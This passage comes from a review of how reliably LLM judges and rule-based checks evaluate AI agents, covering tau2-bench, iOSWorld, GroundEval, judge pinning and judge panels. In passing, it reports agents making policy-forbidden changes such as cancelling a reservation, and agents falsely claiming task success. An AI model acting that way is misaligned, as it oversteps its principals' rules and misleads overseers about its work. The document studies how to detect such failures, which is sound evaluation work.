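Seeing the correct calls helped QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but lowered average alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost all of Gemini's drop came from the order of calls, where its alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2%.

Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, where the judge relies on the reference instead of checking the work. In one example, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The agent never called the shelf-life tool, but with the reference in its prompt, Gemini still gave full marks for the order of its tool calls. Without the reference, Gemini gave 0.5, closer to the rule's 0.67, but it faulted a duplicate call rather than the missing one.

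The explanation is incomplete. The paper also suggests that these judges penalize harmless departures from the reference order, but the rule penalizes those too, so this should bring a judge closer to the rule. A further test is more informative. The researchers gave Gemini a reference from an unrelated workflow, and its alignment on hard requests was 78.9%, the same as with the right one. A judge that really compared the calls with an unrelated list should have failed nearly all of them. It seems that merely having a reference in the prompt changed how Gemini graded, whatever the reference contained. (The main results give 82.2% for Gemini with the right reference in the same setting, so the match may not be exact.)

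Other changes to the judge had mixed effects:

- Rubric: a prompt that defined each criterion beat a free-form one by 4.8 to 6.5 points when Qwen3-32B judged Llama 3.3 70B. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, and the rubric did 0.8 points worse on hard ones.
- Reasoning: turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off never changed its alignment by more than 0.3 points.
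- Temperature: this setting controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Changing it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved average alignment by at most 0.6 points. Individual verdicts could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

GPT-5.4 was both an agent and a judge, so the study is also a small test of self-preference on tool calls. Its scores for its own calls were 0.012 above the rule's on average, which is within the range of its errors for the other four agents. Its scores for the order of its own calls were 0.172 above the rule's, compared with at most 0.008 for any other agent. This could be favouritism, or GPT-5.4 may often put independent calls in a different but harmless order, which any sensible judge would score higher than the rule does. The published check against a second judge gives only an average over all four criteria, so it can't distinguish between these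 explanations.

### A cancelled reservation

Judging finished work is a different test, because the agent has already changed real records and written to the customer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow the cancellation, but the agent cancels anyway and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark's scoring fails the episode because the final database is wrong, while an LLM judge that reads the transcript passes it.

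The episode comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that Advani also used. Im ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks with two agent models, four levels of safeguards and three repeats, for 2,160 episodes in total. The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. It read each transcript twice without seeing the airline's or shop's policy, and the episode counted as a pass if either verdict was a pass.

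The two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. But the judge agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. These counts follow from Im's figures:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passes | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Benchmark fails | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

Cohen's kappa for this table is only 0.07, and a judge that passed every episode would have agreed with the benchmark on 53.4% of them. That judge would also have agreed with itself 100% of the time. Agreement with the benchmark measures validity, or whether the verdicts are right, while a judge's agreement with itself measures repeatability.

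Repeatability can show that a judge's error rate is above some minimum, but not that it is low. When a judge passes and fails the same episode, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If its verdicts differ on a share d of episodes, its average error rate is at least d/2. Here d is 1.8%, so the judge is wrong at least 0.9% of the time, but its error rate could still be 40%.

### Stronger judges, with and without the policy

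The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They recorded whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it unchanged. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, the main judge's verdicts matched their labels for task correctness 58.4% of the time, and the benchmark's scoring matched them 81.8% of the time.

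The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. The humans failed about 43% of episodes, so the judge passed roughly 92% of those it should have failed. Its sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, which makes the correction formula for pass rates useless.

In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a change that the policy forbade. The main judge passed all 11, and did so again when Im added the policy to its prompt. The judge's transcripts had been shortened to save space, so Im repeated the test with full transcripts and two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two columns below are calculated from Im's weighted figures.

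| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Failed tasks passed | Successful tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 89% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 77% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 | 79% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 | 0% | 74% |
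| Boundary check | 0 | 2 | 50% | 3% |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 | 16% | 20% |

The two GPT-4.1 models passed nearly everything even when they had the policy, which reflects worse on them than their results without it, because the policy gave them the relevant rules. GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better without the policy. With it, Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that the humans considered correct in every respect.

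Some of those 40 may reflect a stricter reading of the policy. The annotators had agreed to count an episode as compliant if the agent corrected its missteps by the end, but a judge could reasonably fail the same episode for those missteps. The annotators also found policy compliance hard to assess, with a kappa of about 0.31 before they discussed their disagreements. Calling every episode compliant would match the final labels 68.8% of the time, and none of the four evaluators Im ran on all the episodes did better.

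The boundary check in the table is a simple program Im wrote to compare whether the task calls for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. Its perfect score on forbidden changes is unsurprising, because an episode counted among the 11 only if the agent made a change the task didn't call for, which is what the program detects. It is much weaker on other mistakes. The annotators found 53 episodes in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong. The program caught 24 of them, compared with 34 for Sol without the policy. In most of the episodes it missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent's change had the wrong content or timing.

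Without safeguards, agents in this benchmark made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes but only 0.8% of retail episodes, where fewer tasks require a refusal. The sample of 11 is small, and all three judges came from OpenAI.

An LLM checker can also be too strict when it lacks evidence. One of the safeguards was a checker that reviewed each planned change before the agent could make it. In one retail run, it rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared 950 characters into the tool result, but the checker received only the first 800 characters of each message.

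Advani gave judges even more help on the same benchmark by putting the full task specification in the prompt. Advani measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and none of the five judges exceeded 0.65 under any prompt. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, though it had the advantage of training on labelled runs from the benchmark. Advani recommends such classifiers only for choosing which runs a person should check.

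### Errors inserted on purpose

Research agents search for sources and write long reports, so there is usually no final database to compare. To create known outcomes, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, took good runs by research agents and had a language model insert one error into a copy of each, leaving everything else unchanged. Two people checked that the error was in the copy and not in the original. The result is 472 pairs, with 140 errors in the agents' reasoning, 132 in their tool use and 200 in the final reports.

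The inserted errors vary a lot. One edit swaps two citation numbers, so that each claim points to the wrong source. Another changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound, in a sentence about fertilizer. A third introduces a grammatical mistake by changing "admits" to "admit".

The judge scores the original and the damaged copy separately, and it succeeds only if the original gets a higher score. GPT-OSS-120B had the best result for reasoning errors (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best results for tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%). These rates aren't directly comparable with a coin toss, because a tie counts as a miss, and ties happen easily when a judge rates long documents on a few five-point scales. A tie also seems reasonable when two versions of a long report differ only by a small grammatical mistake.

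The differences between types of error are more useful. Here are the success rates on tool use for three of the strongest judges:

| Inserted error | Pairs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 11 | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong or missing inputs, or irrelevant results | 67 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 49.3% |
| Claim that the retrieved sources don't support | 54 | 37.0% | 46.3% | 51.9% |

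A judge can spot a wrong tool from its name, but to catch an unsupported claim it must find the right source and check the claim against it. The exact figures for wrong tools are uncertain because there were only 11 pairs. Even so, an evaluator who tests a judge only on obvious mistakes will overestimate how well it catches fabrication.

Judges did much better when they scored one step at a time. On reasoning errors, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because the judge compared the step that contained the error. In real use, nobody knows where the error is, so the judge would have to score every step, with a chance of a false alarm each time. Scoring the whole run worked better for some problems, such as a report that gradually drifts off topic.

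### The case for replacing judges with rules

Flynt (2026) argues in *GroundEval* that rules should replace LLM judges for agents that work with company records. To decide whether an agent relied on legitimate evidence, a judge would need to know which files each employee may open, when each file was created and where the agent should have looked. Once an evaluator has put this information in machine-readable form, a program can apply it directly. The same trace then always gets the same score, so any change in the score after an update must come from the agent.

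GroundEval asks three kinds of question. Some test whether an agent checked the right places before claiming that something doesn't exist. Others ask what a particular employee could have known on a given date, or whether one event caused another. The score combines the answer A with the search process T:

score = (w_A · A + w_T · T) · (1 − v)²

The weights w_A and w_T depend on the type of question, and v measures how often the agent's tool calls broke rules on access or dates. If v is 50%, the agent loses three-quarters of its score.

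In Flynt's main example, the agent had to find out whether a colleague had created a certain wiki page. The agent answered no and described a plausible search, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Its answer scored 0 (weight 0.3) and its search scored 0.273 (weight 0.7), for a total of 0.191 with no violations. Two LLM judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the same response 0.9 and 0.85, and Kimi's verdict praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity on that date.

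The judges saw only the question and the response, though, so the example doesn't show how a judge with the trace would have done.

### What the rules get wrong

Rule-based checks also make mistakes, and they repeat the same mistakes every time. In Im's study, the benchmark's scoring failed 9 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. AgentRewardBench, which compared web-agent evaluators with expert labels, also found that rule-based checks under-report success.

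A common cause of wrong scores is a valid alternative that the stored answer doesn't include. Verma and colleagues had a person review the rule's scores for 120 hard records. The reviewer accepted 92.7% of the scores overall but 82.5% of those for inputs. In about 16 of the 21 disputed input scores, the agent had supplied an extra input that the tool allows but the stored call didn't use. In other cases, the agent chose a tool with a different name that did the same job. The true error rate may be higher, because the reviewer could see the rule's score before deciding whether to accept it.

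These errors can change which judge looks best. On the same 120 records, QwQ-32B had the highest alignment with the rule, at 82.9%. When the researchers replaced the disputed scores with the reviewer's, QwQ-32B's alignment fell to 74.3%, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell only from 82.2% to 79.4% and became the highest.

A rule can also rest on a doubtful idea of what is correct. One GroundEval question asks whether an employee in human resources could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The stored answer is no, because her role has no access to meeting transcripts. The agent answered yes, pointing out that she had attended a meeting with both of them. That meeting doesn't prove she knew about this discussion, but people learn things in meetings without reading the transcript, and a rule based on file permissions can't account for that.

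Flynt doesn't compare the scores with human ratings, and on some types of question the test agent scored oddly lower with full access to the records than with no tools. On questions about causes, its answers scored 0.063 with full access and 0.220 with no tools. On questions about missing items, the scores were 0.359 and 0.487. The searches may have misled the agent, or the stored answers may not be the ones a careful reader of the records would give.

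Rules that check only the final database, by contrast, pass agents that reach the right result in the wrong way. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which 27% to 78% of the successes on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark broke procedure, for example by skipping a required policy check. That study used LLM judges for some of its criteria, so its figures depend partly on the judges' accuracy.

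Finally, a rule measures only what someone has written into it. Flynt explicitly leaves out style, persuasion, creativity and subjective quality. Suppose two agents issue the same correct refund, but one tells the customer the amount and when it should arrive, while the other replies "Done." A database check scores them the same, and only a person or an LLM judge reading the replies can tell which helped the customer more.

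## Running the judge again, pinning it and replacing it

Unlike a program that checks a database, an LLM judge may give the same trace different scores, because its output is partly random and the model behind it can change between evaluations. Evaluators can measure the randomness by running the judge again, and they can prevent the model from changing by pinning the judge to one version of it. When they eventually have to replace the judge, they need a way to tell whether a change in scores came from the agents or from the judge.

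### What a pinned judge consists of

A name such as "GPT-4o" doesn't identify a judge, because OpenAI has released several dated versions under that name. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the dated version of their judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, which tests how well research agents revise their reports after feedback. They used gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14 at temperature 0 for all the judging.

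Their study needs a stable judge more than most because it compares two scores for the same report. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes but damaged 16–28% of what the reports had previously covered. If the judge became stricter between scoring the draft and scoring the revision, that alone could look like damage. So could noise in the judge's scores, since some criteria would drop from met to unmet even if the report hadn't changed. Judging the unchanged draft twice would show how much of the measured damage is noise.

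Besides the version, an evaluator has to fix at least four things:

- Prompt: some of Chen and colleagues' criteria describe faults that a report should avoid. The judge sometimes gave these a full score when the fault was absent, the opposite of what the scoring required, so the researchers added a short reminder.
- Temperature: at 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness. In AgentJudgeBench, a higher temperature hardly changed the judges' average accuracy.
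- Reasoning setting: in OSWorld-Pro, maximum reasoning improved GPT-5.6 Sol's average but made it worse at recognizing infeasible subgoals.
- Parsing rule: this determines what the software records when it can't read the judge's verdict.

The parsing rule can undermine a large result. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. The software counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from the small model's unreadable first-round replies, and the researchers don't credit the gain to the debate.

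The material a pinned judge reads can also change. Chen and colleagues check citations against the text of live web pages, so the same report could score lower next year if a cited page has changed. Saving the pages along with the report would prevent this.

### Comparability and old mistakes

*TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system that writes new tools for search agents. Following earlier papers on such agents, it still used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as its judge in November 2026. Results are easier to compare across papers that use the same judge, if the version and prompt also match. The paper gives a dated version for its GPT-5 agent, but its description of the evaluation identifies the judge only as GPT-4o.

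The new tools raised average accuracy by about 1 to 3 points. Each score is the mean of three complete runs, because the search engine, the agent and the judge all vary. Averaging reduces this noise, but it can't remove a systematic error. If GPT-4o accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, it will probably do so in every run. Three complete runs also don't show how much of the variation comes from the judge. The researchers would have to run the judge three times on one saved set of answers to measure that.

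A pinned judge needs a new check for each task, as results with GPT-4.1 mini show. In Im's study of customer service, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but passed most of the failed episodes. Chen and colleagues used a model of the same name to check whether a report covers a stated point, and two of the researchers agreed with at least 95% of the 60 verdicts they reviewed. That is encouraging, but they reviewed only criteria that the judge had marked as damaged, so their review gives little evidence about damage the judge missed.

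A judge can also become less suitable over time. Better agents may do work that it can't follow, and developers may learn which answers it scores highly. The company that hosts the model may also withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the evaluation. An open-weight judge avoids this last problem because evaluators can keep a copy, but they still have to record exactly which version they used. The judge in *BabelJudge*, for example, was a version of Qwen2.5-7B compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which may give different verdicts from the full model.

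### Repeat runs and small changes

According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google's October 2026 advice on auditing LLM judges is to score the same output several times and calculate the variance. Large swings suggest that the scoring guide is ambiguous. Google also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa.

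*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes a broader set of tests. Its software makes altered copies of a response and checks whether a judge still gives the expected score. The researchers used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected score. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge decides whether a response is harmful, and in PERSUADE it scores a student essay from 1 to 6.

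| Version shown to the judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Extra blank lines, spaces or indents (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally do more harm than paraphrasing, but the row for identical copies weakens that conclusion. Only the HarmBench results clearly fit it, with layout scores 7 to 18 points below those for identical copies. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did far more harm than layout changes. On PERSUADE, the judges rarely gave the expected score even for identical copies, so the low layout scores can't be attributed to the blank lines. Each altered version also came from only about ten source items, so one different verdict can change a judge's score by up to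 10 points.

These figures don't measure repeatability alone either, because a judge that gives an essay the same wrong score ten times would get 0%.

Dev and colleagues also edited 32 agent transcripts so that 16 violated the scoring rules and 16 satisfied them. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each classified 29 correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 26 right, but Claude missed five violations, while Gemini wrongly flagged four of the clean transcripts. Claude Opus had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often returned a score that contradicted its own written reasoning, an error that a program can't detect if it reads only the score.

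BabelJudge tests whether a judge works equally well in different languages. It damages a good answer, for example by cutting sentences or changing numbers, and the judge has to prefer the original in both orders. Accuracy was 83.5% in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili the judge gave the same verdict in both orders only 48% of the time, compared with 63% to 67% in the other languages.

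The Swahili result suggests that checking a judge in English isn't enough if it will be used in other languages. The exact gaps are less certain because the study used only ten original answers per language and one small judge. The tests may also not be equally hard across languages. One of them removes words that look like names, identifying them partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. BabelJudge reports no results for its nine tests on agents' traces.

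### Six judges for the same phone agent

Giving the same runs to several judges is the most direct way to find out how much the choice of judge matters. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) did this in *iOSWorld* for agents that operate a simulated iPhone, whose 26 apps hold the messages, bookings and bank records of one fictional user. The published judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, reads the screenshots, the agent's actions and its final answer, then passes or fails the run.

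Four people labelled 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers gave the same runs to five other judges:

| Judge | Runs passed | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.2% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (published judge) | 39.1% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.2% | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.5% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 0.51 |

The outlier is GPT-5.4, the larger version of the published judge. It wrongly failed 27 runs and wrongly passed only one. An evaluator who "upgraded" from GPT-5.4 Mini to GPT-5.4 would have cut the agent's score almost in half without any change in the agent. (The researchers' counts of disagreements imply that the humans passed 52 runs, or 40.6%, although one of their tables gives 35.2%.)

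The judging procedure needs pinning as much as the model, because the way a judge receives the material affects its results. When GPT-5.4 Mini judged each screenshot separately and the software kept the best result for each criterion, the average score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 from the humans. Kappa for whole tasks fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

GPT-5.4 Mini might also have favoured the two OpenAI agents in the benchmark. To check this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge the OpenAI agents' runs. The agents saw either screenshots alone or screenshots with a text description of the items on the screen.

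| Agent | Published judge | Gemini 3 Flash | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with text | 37.0% | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with text | 33.6% | 34.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, screenshots only | 15.6% | 17.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots only | 12.5% | 14.8% | 20.3% |

Gemini passed more of the OpenAI agents' runs than the OpenAI judge did in all four settings. It passed fewer of Claude's runs, so it wasn't simply more lenient. This is good evidence that the published judge didn't inflate OpenAI's scores.

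The last column is harder to explain. Jang and colleagues say that the audit used a subset of runs (127 or 128 per setting, on a benchmark of 133 tasks) and that its figures aren't the official results. But GPT-5.4 Mini with text passed 43 runs in the audit and only 21 in the main results, so either the runs or the judging must have differed. This difference matters because the paper concludes that the text description doesn't help smaller models. The description lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's score by 10 points in the main results but raised it by 18 in the audit.

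### Why a ranking can survive a new judge

The order of the four settings was the same under both judges, even though every score changed. The formula for a judge's pass rate explains how this can happen. Rearranged, it is:

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) · p

Here p is the agent's true pass rate, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If Se and Sp are the same for every agent and add up to more than 1, then q rises whenever p rises, and the judge ranks the agents correctly however harsh or lenient it is.

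Suppose three agents have true pass rates of 60%, 50% and 40%. A lenient judge with Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.70 gives them 69%, 62.5% and 56%. A strict judge with Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.95 gives them 44%, 37.5% and 31%. The strict judge's scores are 25 points lower, but the order of the agents and the gaps between them are the same under both judges.

In practice, a judge's error rates differ between agents. Switching the judge to Gemini raised the score of GPT-5.4 with text by 7.1 points and that of GPT-5.4 Mini with text by 0.8. The agent that was already ahead got the larger increase. If the other agent had got it instead, the two would have swapped places. A ranking is therefore safest when the gaps between agents' scores are larger than the differences in how much a new judge changes those scores.

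Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, rely on agreement between judges to argue that their rankings are safe. The benchmark asks questions about long agent traces to test how well memory systems preserve what happened. The judge, Qwen3-32B, compares each answer with a reference. It agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers, and its agreement with four other judges was:

- GPT-5.4: 92.8%
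- GPT-5.2: 91.8%
- Claude 4.6: 88.8%
- DeepSeek-V3.2: 84.7%

All 300 answers came from GPT-5.2, so the comparison can't test whether the choice of judge affects the ranking, though Zhao and colleagues take this result as added confidence that it doesn't. DeepSeek disagreed on about 46 answers. If most of those disagreements went in one direction, GPT-5.2's score would shift by up to 15 points, and another system's score might shift by a different amount.

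The researchers' own system would probably still rank first under a new judge, since it scored 57.2% and the next best scored 46.1%. The order below it is much less certain, because three systems scored between 44.8% and 46.1% and a new judge could easily reorder them. To find out, the researchers would need to have a second judge score every system's saved answers.

### One judge or a panel

Some evaluators use several judges and take a vote or an average, as ToolGrad did when it moved from one judge to four. The idea of replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller ones comes from a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues.

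A panel helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

Accuracy rises from 80% to 89.6%. The gain shrinks as the judges' errors become more similar. Yang and colleagues model this by giving each case its own probability q that a judge gets it right:

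q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy, and ρ is how correlated its errors are across votes, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, taking three votes raises accuracy from 80% to 80.5%. When errors are this correlated, most cases are either so easy that nearly every vote is right or so misleading that nearly every vote is wrong, so more votes rarely change the outcome.

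A ρ of 0.7 is realistic for repeated votes from one model. Yang and colleagues measured 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. On that benchmark, estimates of a panel's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed independent errors and by 0.8 points when they included ρ. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Those judges shared a prompt, and a misleading answer may lead several models to the same error.

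The RAND tests on agent transcripts gave a similar result. The best panel of three judges classified 29 of the 32 transcripts correctly, no more than GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick did alone.

A majority vote can be worse than the best judge alone. Of the 11 forbidden changes in Im's study, GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 without seeing the policy, GPT-4.1 passed 9 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6. The two weaker judges must both have passed at least 8 of the same changes, so a majority vote of the three would have passed those too.

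Panels are more useful when one judge makes errors that the others don't share. In iOSWorld, the other judges agreed with one another much more than with GPT-5.4, so a vote would often have overruled its incorrect fail verdicts. Self-preference may also partly cancel if the judges come from different model families. Google advises running at least two different models and watching for divergence between them. It also suggests giving each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the scores on other criteria.

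Disagreement between judges is a good reason to have a person review a run, but judges can agree and still be wrong. A panel is also harder to keep stable, because the scoring method changes whenever one of its models is withdrawn. A sensible compromise for a long-running leaderboard is to use one pinned judge for the published scores and a second judge from another model family on a sample of runs.

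### How to change judges

A newer or larger judge may not be better at the task. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. From the smallest Qwen3 to the largest, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar but fell from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM, another set of comparisons. Only two of 18 steps from one model to the next made a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and both were from Qwen3's 1.7 billion parameters to 4 billion. None of the MiniMax updates made a significant difference.

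The safest way to switch is to have the old and new judges score one fixed set of saved traces and responses. Here is an invented example with 100 runs from each of two agents:

| | Passed by old judge | Pass became fail | Fail became pass | Passed by new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 8 | 2 | 64 |
| Agent B | 64 | 12 | 1 | 53 |

Suppose agent C is tested after the switch and gets 60% from the new judge. It beats agent B on the new judge's scale, but looks like the weakest of the three when compared with the old scores of 70% and 64%.

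Subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores wouldn't solve the problem. Subtracting the average drop of 8.5 points would put A at 61.5% and B at 55.5%, a gap of 6 points, but the gap under the new judge is 11. Every agent that stays on the leaderboard therefore needs a new score.

The evaluator should also run the old judge twice on the same 200 agent runs. If 20 of its verdicts change, the 23 differences between the old and new judges may be mostly noise. If only two change, most of the 23 differences come from the new judge.

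People can then label the 23 disputed runs without seeing either verdict. Suppose they side with the new judge on 18 and the old one on 5. The new judge is then right on 13 more of the 200 runs, or 6.5 percentage points more accurate on this set. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The comparison needs only 23 labels because the judges gave the same verdict on the other 177 runs. It doesn't reveal mistakes that both judges made, so people should also label a random sample of the runs on which the judges agreed.

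The fixed set should include every agent and every kind of task. In iOSWorld, the published judge's errors were all false passes on single-app tasks and all false failures on multi-app tasks, so a set with only one kind of task would have missed one type of error.

All of this requires evaluators to save the traces, tool results, final responses and raw verdicts from the start. If a company has already withdrawn the old judge, evaluators can still compare its saved verdicts with the new judge's, but they can't rerun it to see how much of the difference is noise.
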